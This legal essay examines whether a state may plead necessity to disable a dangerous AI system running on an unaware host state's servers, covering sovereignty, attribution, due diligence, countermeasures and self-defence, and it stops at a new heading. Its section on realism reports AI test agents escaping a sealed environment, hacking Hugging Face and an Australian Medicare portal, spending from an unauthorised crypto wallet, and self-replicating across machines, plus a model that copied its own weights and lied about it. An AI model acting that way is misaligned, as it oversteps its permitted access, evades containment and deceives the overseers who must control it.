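# Invoking necessity against a blameless host state whose servers an AI system occupies

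## What happens when a dangerous AI system runs on another country's servers?

In international law, the plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Governments and courts developed it for emergencies such as environmental accidents and financial crises. It may also matter for artificial intelligence, because a dangerous AI system could run on computers in a country whose government neither caused the danger nor knows about it, and another country might want to shut those computers down without permission. International law protects the host country against such interference. Most exceptions to that protection require the host country to have agreed to the interference or done something wrong, but necessity requires neither.

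Suppose a company in one country built an AI system that now runs on 400 rented servers in a data centre in a second country (the host state), through accounts paid for with stolen credentials. The system is interfering with the power grid of a third country (the threatened state), where the grid's engineers expect a regional blackout within 36 hours. The data centre also holds hospital records. The host state knows nothing of this. The threatened state has traced the attack to the servers and could stop the system itself, by a remote operation against the machines or by sending people to the building. Either would be a disabling operation, meaning an act that stops the system on the host's servers without the host's consent.

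### Why shutting down the servers is normally unlawful

A state has exclusive authority over its own territory, which includes data centres just as it includes ports and power stations. This holds even if foreigners rent the machines or a foreign AI system occupies them. In the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Agents of the threatened state who entered the data centre and unplugged the servers would break that prohibition, however good their reasons.

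A remote operation is a harder case because nobody crosses a border. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that a state can violate another's sovereignty by making computers there stop working, but reports that its experts could not agree on how much loss of function this takes. Some governments doubt that remote operations violate sovereignty at all. The United Kingdom has held since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle and that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations. In its view, a remote operation is unlawful only if it breaks a more specific prohibition, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

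That dispute matters most for minor operations, such as deleting one malicious program that the server's owner would not miss. A government that shared the British view might conclude that it needed no legal excuse for such an operation. Disabling 400 servers in a building that also holds hospital records is a much larger operation, and a careful legal adviser in the threatened state would assume that it breaches the host's sovereignty and look for a justification.

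The justifications come from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, usually shortened to the Articles on State Responsibility. The UN International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies international law, completed them in 2001. Courts and governments widely treat them as a statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the act, if it is still going on, and make reparation.

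The rules of attribution decide whether conduct counts as a state's own. Whatever a state's organs do in that capacity counts, even when officials exceed their orders, so an operation by the threatened state's army or cyber agency to disable the system counts as the threatened state's own conduct. Private conduct usually does not count unless the people involved acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopted the conduct as its own. The drafters had people and organisations in mind, so these rules apply to an AI system only by analogy. In the example, the system's conduct is clearly not the host's, because nobody in the host's government instructed, controlled or endorsed the system. The host could still be at fault if it had neglected its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take feasible steps against harm it knows is coming from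 its territory, but this government does not know about the harm.

The awkward result is that the victim is the state about to commit a wrongful act. Its own courts and parliament cannot cure that by authorising the operation, because under Article 3 international law alone determines whether an act is wrongful. What the threatened state needs is one of the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness in the Articles on State Responsibility, grounds on which a state is not responsible for an act that would otherwise be unlawful:

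- Consent: the other state validly agreed to the act, and the act stays within the limits of that agreement.
- Self-defence: the act is a lawful measure of self-defence under the UN Charter.
- Countermeasures: the act answers an earlier wrongful act by the state against which it is directed.
- Force majeure: an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply.
- Distress: the person acting has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care.
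- Necessity: the act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, subject to further conditions.

A threatened state with 36 hours left should first call the host state and ask for its consent. If the host agrees in time, the legal problem mostly disappears. But the host's officials may not believe the warning, or may want to investigate before they give a foreign agency access to a data centre full of medical files. The message may also not reach anyone with the authority to agree.

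Force majeure does not fit, because the threatened state is able to leave the servers alone. Distress comes closer, since a blackout can kill people, but Article 24 covers only the lives of the person acting and of those entrusted to that person's care. The standard case is a ship's captain who enters a foreign port without permission to save the crew. A government could argue that its whole population is in its care, but that reading would turn distress into a general emergency power and make necessity almost redundant. Self-defence and countermeasures are also a poor fit, because the host has attacked nobody and broken no rule.

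### How realistic is the example?

Parts of this example have already happened. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. Staff reconstructed the attack using a log of more than 17,000 events, but could not tell which model was behind the agents. For a few days, Hugging Face was in roughly the same position as the threatened state in the example, because it had good evidence that an AI system had attacked it but had no owner to contact.

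The agents belonged to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the tests in an environment that was supposed to be sealed from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained access to the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure on 11–13 July. They were looking for material that would help them solve the test, and used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and OpenAI's staff found the connection on 20 July. They informed Hugging Face the same day, and the company told the public on 21 July.

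Nine days passed between the first compromise and OpenAI's discovery that its own models might be responsible. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. If a grid operator had a day and a half to prevent a blackout, an investigation at OpenAI's pace would end long after the power had failed.

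OpenAI's staff had also seen warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw that agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline and added protections, and testing resumed on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. The law firm HSF Kramer, summarising the companies' first statements, recorded OpenAI's position that it became aware of the issue only after Hugging Face's announcement. The later technical report does not quite contradict that position, but makes it look incomplete. Several people had seen parts of the problem, but the leaders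 in charge of incident response had not understood their significance.

This makes a host state's ignorance more plausible. OpenAI owned the network, ran the tests and had monitoring tools in place, yet it took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. A government that merely has a private data centre on its territory would ordinarily see far less.

The intrusion also passed through the systems of companies with no part in the test. The agents stored credentials and tools in a user's account at an outside storage service. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to attack Hugging Face from there. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been compromised. Although Modal is a company, it is the closest parallel in the episode to a blameless host state.

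The second incident crossed a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme administered by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing a very large number of past test and training runs. The company waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, at an inbox for security tips from the public.

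Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, which is all the time the threatened state has in the example. An urgent request for consent to a disabling operation would have expired before anyone read it. Services Australia's specialists did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. A real request would presumably go through diplomats or intelligence services, which ought to be quicker, but the Australian papers show why it is unsafe to assume that a government knows something because somebody has told one of its offices.

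Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files and that the government did not believe, at that stage, that it had reached any personal information. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI had also reported no evidence that the agent had read patient records or kept a way back in. The direct harm therefore seems to have been slight. The incident still prompted the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to examine reporting duties for AI companies and the flow of information between agencies in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

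Late discovery was common in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October, most of them from May or June and most discovered or disclosed months afterwards. In one case, on 26 June, a model under test paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. Renting 400 servers on stolen credentials is far more serious, but it is the same sort of act. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI confirmed another episode, in which agents took over a German wiki site, only after Reuters had published the story.

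Other developers have had similar trouble. Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) covers disclosures by Anthropic, whose models hacked three organisations during testing, and by Meta and Google. Sometimes it is unclear which developer's system was involved. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes rogue agent activity directed at American federal and state government websites, as reported by Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI.

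No state has yet publicly faced the full example. In the Hugging Face incident, one American company's agents broke into another's systems. The Medicare breach involved a foreign developer and a government's own website, but the intrusion had ended long before anyone in Canberra heard of it, so there was nothing left to disable. Neither incident threatened anything like a power grid.

Control is the largest difference. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Writing about the Hugging Face case the day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI could still identify the model and control its access, and that a model nobody could locate or shut off would be a different and harder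 problem. The difference matters legally too, because if the company in the third country could stop the system on request, a disabling operation would hardly be the only way to save the grid, and the plea of necessity would fail at its first condition.

Experiments have tested whether a system could escape its developer's control in that way, and the results have changed quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that several models could break into a vulnerable server, copy over everything needed to run there, and produce copies that did the same to further machines. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread in a chain across four machines on three continents after a single instruction, with no further human help. Within about a year, the success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, and from zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.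 OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Those figures measure how well models can copy themselves when told to, on test machines with flaws to exploit. They are not evidence that a model would copy itself unasked. Older and weaker evidence of that, which Fortune also mentions, comes from a staged test in which Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights to another server and then gave false answers about it. Qwen3.6-27B is also a small model by current standards. A much larger system would need far more hardware, which somebody would have to pay for and which the data centre's staff might notice. Starting a copy on a stranger's machine is also easier than keeping control of 400 servers after their owner has found out and wants them back. In the example, the owner has not found out, and the threatened state has 36 hours.

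## When is the host state free of fault?

A host state is free of fault if two conditions are met. The AI system's conduct must not count as the state's own under the rules of attribution, and the state must not have breached its duty of due diligence by failing to deal with a danger on its territory.

### Could the AI system's conduct count as the host's own?

The International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility illustrates the rule on private conduct with the *Tellini* case of 1923. Assassins in Greece had killed members of an international commission that was marking the Greek-Albanian border. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminals to justice. Four provisions of the Articles could still conceivably apply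 to an AI system.

Article 4, on state organs, covers every government body from a cabinet to a town council. An AI system is hardly an organ itself, but a government body that runs one is. If a provincial health ministry had started the system on the 400 servers, the attack on the grid would probably count as the host's own act. Under Article 7, this would not change if the ministry had told the system to stay away from foreign networks. The legal researcher Nuno Marques reaches a similar result for AI that states use in cyber operations. He argues that a state that chooses to deploy such a system is responsible for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, even if no one intended them. His argument depends on a choice to deploy the system, and no official made that choice in the example.

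Article 5 extends attribution to bodies outside the government that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, as long as they are acting in that capacity. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible when the company uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. Even if the data centre's operator performed an official function by keeping hospital records, renting servers to strangers would be more like selling tickets. The AI system could come under Article 5 only if the host's law had given it a public task, such as deciding visa applications, and it caused the damage while performing that task.

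Article 8 covers conduct carried out on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. It would easily cover a private hacker whom the host's intelligence service had hired to direct the AI system against the grid. Control without instructions is harder to establish. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed and supplied. It held that even heavy dependence on American support did not make the abuses American acts. They would have counted as American acts only if the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", but it was deciding which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible.

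Neither test would cover a government that merely licenses and taxes a data centre. Owning the data centre would not be enough either, since the Commission treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about the particular conduct. Being able to stop an operation is different from directing it, so the host would not control the system merely because it could cut the power at any time, though a lawyer for the threatened state might argue otherwise. The ability to cut the power matters for due diligence instead.

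Under Article 11, private conduct becomes a state's act if the state later adopts it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure was not at first Iran's act, although Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy. It became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The Commission says that verbal approval alone is not enough. A host that learned about the AI system and did nothing would therefore not have adopted the attack. It would come much closer to doing so if it kept the servers running and offered to switch them off in return for the lifting of sanctions.

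Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says without qualification that the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". This is too broad, because it would cover a system run by a ministry, but it is right for the example.

### What must a host do about a danger on its territory?

A host that is not responsible for the attack may still be responsible for letting it continue. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, which the ICJ decided in 1949. British warships were passing through a channel in Albanian waters that seemed safe because minesweepers had cleared it in 1944 and checked it again in 1945. According to an ICJ summary, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing her, and forty-five officers and sailors died.

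The Court never established who had laid the mines. According to a summary of the judgment by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, circumstantial evidence showed that nobody could have laid them without the Albanian government's knowledge. Albania therefore had a duty to warn the ships, and it was responsible because it had not. The Court relied partly on the principle that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

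Albania had a duty to warn even though nobody had identified the minelayers, so a host today could not excuse itself by pointing out that nobody knows who, if anyone, is behind an AI system. The Court also thought Albania had enough time to warn the British ships, although its lookouts had reported them not quite two hours before the first explosion.

In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, the ICJ refused to presume that a state knows, or ought to know, about every unlawful act on its territory. But it made knowledge easier to prove by letting a victim rely on indirect evidence, since a victim can seldom investigate inside another state's borders.

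The Tallinn Manual 2.0 adapts this duty to cyber operations. Its Rule 6, examined in detail in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021), requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such an operation. The duty therefore applies only if the host knows about the operation, the harm is serious, and the host can feasibly act.

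The host state's fault can be assessed without deciding whether an AI system can itself break international law. The Manual applies Rule 6 to conduct by private actors if it would have been unlawful had the host state done it. Shutting down a foreign power grid clearly meets that test. Norway adds that it doesn't matter whether those conducting the operation are in the host state or using its computers from abroad.

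Coco and de Souza Dias object that the "serious adverse consequences" requirement does not come from *Corfu Channel*. They think the experts borrowed it from a separate rule against causing significant harm across borders, best known from an arbitration over damage that a Canadian smelter caused in the United States. A regional blackout would be serious enough on either view. Timing is a harder problem, because Coco and de Souza Dias hold that a state must act as soon as it knows of the risk but breaches the duty only when harm occurs. A host that ignored a warning could therefore argue, until the blackout began, that it had not yet broken any rule. This argument is weak in the example, because the system is already interfering with the grid. It would be stronger if the system had gained access but not yet interfered.

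### Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

Governments disagree about whether the *Corfu Channel* duty applies to computers. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online guide by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects their statements. In 2020, Israel said that due diligence in cyberspace was a voluntary norm, not a binding rule. It argued that due diligence suits environmental law because a government can oversee a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. It did not count cooperation between national cyber offices as evidence of a binding rule, because states had not cooperated out of a sense of legal obligation.

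Germany said in 2021 that due diligence applies to cyber operations and is particularly important there because networks are so interconnected. In its view, a state that neglects this duty may become liable in connection with the acts of private parties. CCDCOE lists 11 other states that accept a binding duty, including Japan, France and Australia, and the African Union adopted a common position to the same effect in 2024. The United Kingdom sees too little state practice to support a binding rule, and New Zealand is not yet convinced that one exists.

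The United States took a middle position in 2021. It said that it had not found enough evidence for a general duty of due diligence, but that a state which receives notice of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". A host that had received a proper warning would therefore have to act on the American view as well as on the German one.

Coco and de Souza Dias think the dispute is largely about a label. In their view, existing duties apply to computers by default, without proof that states have agreed to a special rule of "cyber due diligence". This seems right as a matter of legal method, since the Court in 1949 did not look for a special rule about minefields. Israel still has a practical point, because Albania could watch its own coast, while few governments can see what is running inside a private data centre. This difficulty is a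 reason to be strict about what counts as knowledge, but less obviously a reason to excuse a government that already knows. If Israel is right, though, even a host that refuses to help may have broken no rule, and many more hosts would count as blameless.

### Is it enough that the host should have known?

Governments that accept the duty disagree about what a state must know for it to apply. The Netherlands, Austria, Norway, Sweden and the African Union, among others, extend it to cases where a state should have known about the operation. New Zealand says that if a binding duty exists, it should apply only when a state actually knew. Ireland accepts that "ought to have been aware" can be enough, but adds that states have no shared understanding of when it is.

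Norway offers the most practical test, which is whether the state would have become aware of the activity in the normal course of events. Under this test, a state is more likely to be at fault if the attackers used well-known malware that is easy to detect than if they used something sophisticated and new. A dangerous AI system that writes its own tools would usually be using the second kind. OpenAI was slow to understand its own agents, so it would be odd to conclude that a government should have noticed a similar system on someone else's servers.

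ORF's *The responsibility to inspect due diligence in cyberspace* raises the concern that a "should have known" standard could encourage governments to monitor and control networks more closely. Austria, Norway, the Czech Republic and Costa Rica have tried to rule that out by denying that states have a general obligation to monitor. The Tallinn experts also rejected such an obligation, citing technical limits and privacy.

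Coco and de Souza Dias would require somewhat more of states than the Tallinn experts do. They agree that a state need not search for every threat, but argue that a state which already has technology for detecting malicious operations must use it as far as possible, within the limits of human rights law. On this view, a country with an advanced cyber agency would find it harder to plead ignorance than a poor country with none. The same reasoning would apply to a government that monitored large AI workloads for other purposes, such as enforcing export controls or planning electricity supply, and overlooked an obvious anomaly.

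### Could weak regulation be a fault in itself?

A threatened state might argue that the host was at fault much earlier, because it let anyone run anything in its data centres. Partnership on AI staff offer a starting point for this argument in a recent Just Security article, where they write that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. They also concede that responsibility usually depends on foreseeable harm, and that AI agents may behave unpredictably.

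Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the more ambitious argument that states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They combine the duty to protect life under human rights law with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against irreversible harm. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law but acknowledge that its exact content is debated. Even if they are right, their argument gives the threatened state little help. It concerns extinction, a much greater harm than a regional blackout, and it concerns the development of AI, so the duty would fall mainly on the country where the company built the system.

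General cyber law gives the threatened state a better argument. Austria holds that every state must have the minimum infrastructure and capacity to deal with harmful cyber activity on its territory. Coco and de Souza Dias treat this as an obligation to achieve a result that varies with a state's resources, and they count an adequate cybercrime law as part of the minimum. Costa Rica's examples of diligent behaviour include having a national emergency response team and an official point of contact. If the host had the resources for a cybercrime law and an office to receive warnings, but had neither, it might have breached its duty before anyone tried to warn it.

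A host is much harder to fault merely for not requiring data centres to check their customers' identities. None of the government positions that CCDCOE collects mentions such a duty. The threatened state would also have to connect the missing rule to the harm, and an AI system that paid with stolen credentials might have passed an identity check. Ireland's position suggests one exception. Ireland expects a state to take preventive measures when it knows of an identifiable risk that people in its jurisdiction plan harmful operations. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a host would be easier to fault if it had learned that the same data centre had already rented servers to two runaway systems and had done nothing. After the incidents of 2026, any government would find it difficult to claim that it could not have imagined such a system, but this general awareness does not show that it knew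 one was running in a particular data centre.

### Four versions of the example

A host state that does not know about the system is blameless unless the threatened state can show that the host should have known. Suppose the system runs in a private company's data centre, hidden among paying customers, and nobody has complained. Coco and de Souza Dias mention a proposal to presume knowledge when an operation comes from non-commercial infrastructure under a government's exclusive control, but that would not cover a private data centre.

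Suppose the threatened state warns the host, and the host acts. The host's cyber agency confirms the report and engineers start to isolate the servers, but the system has a hidden connection and the blackout happens anyway. The host is still blameless because due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which means the host must make a proper effort but need not succeed. Italy expressly states that a government that makes its best efforts is not liable if they fail.

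A slow response is harder to judge. The host might need a court order to interfere with a building that holds hospital records, and the court might not sit until after the weekend. The host's own law would not excuse a breach. But Austria describes the standard as the care reasonably expected from an average "good government", and such a government would not disconnect a hospital's records on an outsider's unverified claim. The host might therefore act reasonably and still be too slow to save the grid.

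In another version, the host accepts the warning but lacks the means to act on it. Capacity matters in almost every government's account of due diligence. The African Union limits the duty to what is feasible with the state's available means, and Estonia would consider technical, political and legal capacity. A government that did not control the region where the data centre was located, or could not tell which servers to disconnect, would probably be blameless.

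However, lack of means is not a complete excuse. Almost any functioning government can send police to a building and have its staff switch off 400 machines, even if it could never analyse what was running on them. Austria thinks that a state must at least inform the victim, and Estonia includes accepting assistance among the steps that due diligence could involve. A host that pleaded incapacity while refusing offers of technical advice would not seem diligent. But it would not necessarily have to let foreign agents into the building, because it would still decide whether to consent to their presence.

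The host state is clearly at fault only if it is told, could act and refuses. In an almost identical example from Austria, a victim traces a ransomware attack to another state's territory and notifies that state, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria considers the refusal a violation, even though the victim could not attribute the attack to that state. The Netherlands likewise says that it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, whether or not a state was behind it. Governments that reject a binding duty of due diligence might disagree that the host is at fault, although the United States would not if the host had received notice.

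Even then, the host is responsible for its own failure and not for the attack. *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace* (Chircop, 2018) proposes making due diligence a standard of attribution, so that a state that failed to stop an operation would be responsible for the operation itself. The refusing host would then be legally responsible for attacking the grid. This is a minority view, and it is hard to reconcile with the Tehran case, where the ICJ kept Iran's failure to protect the embassy separate from its later adoption of the seizure. Even without attribution, Denmark and Switzerland would allow countermeasures against a state that fails in due diligence, whereas *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) describes countermeasures as available only against operations attributable to a state.

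### What must a warning contain?

Because fault depends partly on what the host knows, a warning can quickly change its legal position. Suppose the threatened state sends one with 36 hours left. Three hours later, the host's cyber agency confirms that the servers are sending commands to the grid. The host now actually knows, so whether it "should have known" no longer matters. If, two hours after that, its government refused to act, the host would have gone from blameless to at fault within five hours of the warning, with 31 hours left.

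No treaty lays down what such a warning must contain. Japan speaks of a "credible notification" that people in a country may be involved in an operation with serious consequences, such as damage to critical infrastructure, although its example concerns people whom that country supports. For an AI system on rented servers, the elements of due diligence suggest what a credible warning would need:

- the location of the servers, with network addresses and any account details the threatened state has;
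- logs or other technical records that connect those servers to the interference and that the host's specialists can check for themselves;
- the grid engineers' forecast of when the blackout will come and whom it will affect;
- a specific request, such as isolating the 400 servers while leaving the hospital records online, and the name of someone who can answer questions at any hour.

The warning should explain why an ordinary complaint to the data centre or the developer will not solve the problem. Otherwise officials may reasonably pass the warning on to the company and wait. It does not need to identify who built the system or prove that it is an AI. The host can disconnect a server without knowing what kind of program is running on it, and Austria's ransomware example does not require the victim to attribute the attack to the host.

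How a message is delivered matters as well as what it says, as OpenAI's unread email about the Medicare breach showed. It is unclear whether a state "knows" about a message that only a junior office has received. The attribution rules cover what state organs do, not when a junior office's knowledge becomes the government's. A careful threatened state would contact the host's foreign ministry and cyber agency, as well as its own embassy, at once and keep a record of each call. In any case, it has to ask for help before acting alone.

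The threatened state's hardest decision may be how much evidence to share with the host. The logs that would convince the host could also reveal how its intelligence agencies traced the attack, and the host may be a rival. If the threatened state sends only a claim without evidence, the host can reasonably ask for more, and it remains blameless while it waits for an answer.

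## Why do countermeasures and self-defence fail against a blameless host?

Suppose the threatened state has sent its warning, the host is still asking for evidence, and 20 hours remain before the blackout. The threatened state's lawyers would probably try countermeasures and self-defence first. Arimatsu and Schmitt observe that debate about how states may answer cyber operations has concentrated on these two grounds. Neither justifies action against a blameless host, for different reasons.

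### Why does a countermeasure need a wrongdoer?

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state takes against a state that has broken the law, to make it comply. The International Law Commission gives the example of an air travel arbitration between France and the United States. France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this, although the suspension cost the French carriers rather more than France's refusal had cost the Americans.

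Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses a countermeasure only towards the state that committed the earlier breach, and Articles 49 to 53 set the main conditions. Under Article 49, the injured state may take countermeasures only to induce that state to stop its wrongful act and make reparation. Because the aim is compliance and not punishment, the injured state should choose reversible measures as far as possible, and Article 53 requires it to end them once the other state complies. A blameless host has no wrongful act to stop and owes no reparation, so a countermeasure against it could not serve this aim.

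Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. This limit protects even a state that has broken the law. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, the ICJ found that Hungary had breached a treaty by abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. It still held that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting the river, because this deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. A blameless host has committed no wrongful act whose gravity could be weighed.

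Under Article 52, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In an urgent case it may skip the announcement and the offer, but the article has no such exception for the call to comply. In allowing for urgency, the Commission was thinking of states that might quickly move their money out of foreign banks to escape a freeze. A threatened state with 20 hours left could also claim urgency, but it would still have to tell the host which obligation it was breaking.

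A countermeasure must also respond to a "previous" wrongful act, as the ICJ said in the Danube case, so the threatened state cannot take one merely because it expects the host to refuse. If, as Coco and de Souza Dias argue, a state breaches its duty of due diligence only when harm occurs, a government that wants to prevent the harm might have to wait for some of it before it could take countermeasures.

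### Could someone else's fault justify the operation?

The developer's home country might be at fault even if the host is not. Suppose its government had known for weeks that the AI system had escaped and had done nothing. The threatened state might then be entitled to freeze that government's assets. It could not rely on the same breach to disable servers in the host state, because it owes the host a separate duty to respect the host's sovereignty.

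The Commission supports this point with the *Cysne* arbitration of 1930. The tribunal refused to excuse Germany's conduct towards Portugal as a reprisal because reprisals were permissible only against the state that provoked them, although it accepted that they might incidentally affect people from an innocent state. The Commission likewise accepts that suspending a trade agreement with one state may bankrupt a company in a third state. The third state can complain only if the measure breaches an obligation owed to it.

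Cyber operations often harm third states as a side effect. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, gives the example of a state that answers an attack by shutting down foreign infrastructure that a whole region's communications depend on. The shutdown might be a lawful countermeasure against one state but a breach of obligations to its neighbours. In the AI example, the host's servers are the target, so the harm to the host is direct rather than a side effect.

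The threatened state could also be wrong about who is to blame. Suppose it believed that the host's intelligence service was running the system, disabled the servers as a countermeasure, and learned a week later about the stolen credentials. Its honest belief would not excuse the act. According to the Commission, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" and may be responsible for its own wrongful act if its assessment was wrong. The state must also prove that it was entitled to act.

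The Commission says the other circumstances precluding wrongfulness carry the same risk, so pleading necessity does not protect a government from its mistakes either. But a state that pleads necessity does not have to show that the host was at fault, which is a good reason to prefer necessity when the evidence about the host is unclear.

### Can a due diligence breach fill the gap?

The threatened state might argue that the host itself committed a wrongful act by failing to stop the system. The countermeasure would then respond to the host's omission, so the attack would not need to be attributed to the host. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* accepts this argument for operations by private actors. Arimatsu and Schmitt also accept it in certain circumstances, but they otherwise tie countermeasures to conduct attributable to a state.

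The argument works only against a host that is at fault, so it fails in the example. If the host refused to help, a countermeasure would become possible, but a strict reading of Article 49 could still rule out a disabling operation. The threatened state would be doing the host's job itself, which does not obviously induce the host to do its duty. The threatened state could reply that many countermeasures are mainly meant to end a continuing breach, and that switching off the system would do so. Arimatsu and Schmitt seem to favour this more generous reading, since they treat countermeasures as a possible basis for "hack backs", or operations against the systems from which an attack comes.

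Proportionality could also prevent an effective response. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that the limit depends on the harm the injured state has suffered, not on what it would take to stop the wrongful act. Suppose the system had so far caused only brief power cuts, and the only way to disable it was to shut down the whole data centre, including the hospital records. The law of countermeasures might then forbid the threatened state from doing so.

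A threatened state without the technical skill to disable the servers would need an ally, and governments disagree about whether an ally may take or assist with countermeasures. Estonia has said allies may do so, while France has said they may not. Article 50 also rules out countermeasures that involve force.

An operation against a server might well count as force. Deeks (2013), in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, argues that a state does not use force against another country merely by sending its response through that country's public networks. But if the response damages a server there, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the general ban on force between states, applies. Deeks compares such damage to cutting a telephone line. A remote operation that stopped the AI system but left the machines intact would be harder to classify. If it was force, the threatened state would probably have to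 rely on self-defence, since it is disputed whether necessity can cover force at all.

### Is a blackout an armed attack?

Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility recognises lawful self-defence as an excuse. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that only the "most grave" forms of force are armed attacks. The United States holds instead that any unlawful use of force triggers the right of self-defence.

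The usual test for a cyber operation is whether its scale and effects are comparable to those of a grave attack with conventional weapons. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, reports wide agreement on this test but none on how to apply it. A blackout that destroyed transformers and killed patients would be a strong candidate, much stronger than one that left a region dark for an evening and damaged nothing. In 2021, Arimatsu and Schmitt found that only France had openly said that a cyber operation without physical damage or injury could justify a forceful response, and that no state had yet relied on self-defence to answer a cyber operation.

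Timing is also a problem because the system is already interfering with the grid but the blackout is still hours away. According to O'Meara, many scholars accept a right to use force against an imminent armed attack, but state practice is inconclusive, and the African Union has recently noted the uncertainty. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 would let a state act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively. On that view, the threatened state would have a fairly good argument in the final hours.

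The threatened state would still have to show that force was a last resort. O'Meara explains that force is unlawful if defensive measures on the victim's own networks would reliably stop the attack. The state therefore could not use force if the grid operator could repair the weakness or safely disconnect its control computers. Writers on self-defence also call this condition "necessity", but it limits the right of self-defence and is separate from the plea in Article 25.

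### Does self-defence cover private attackers?

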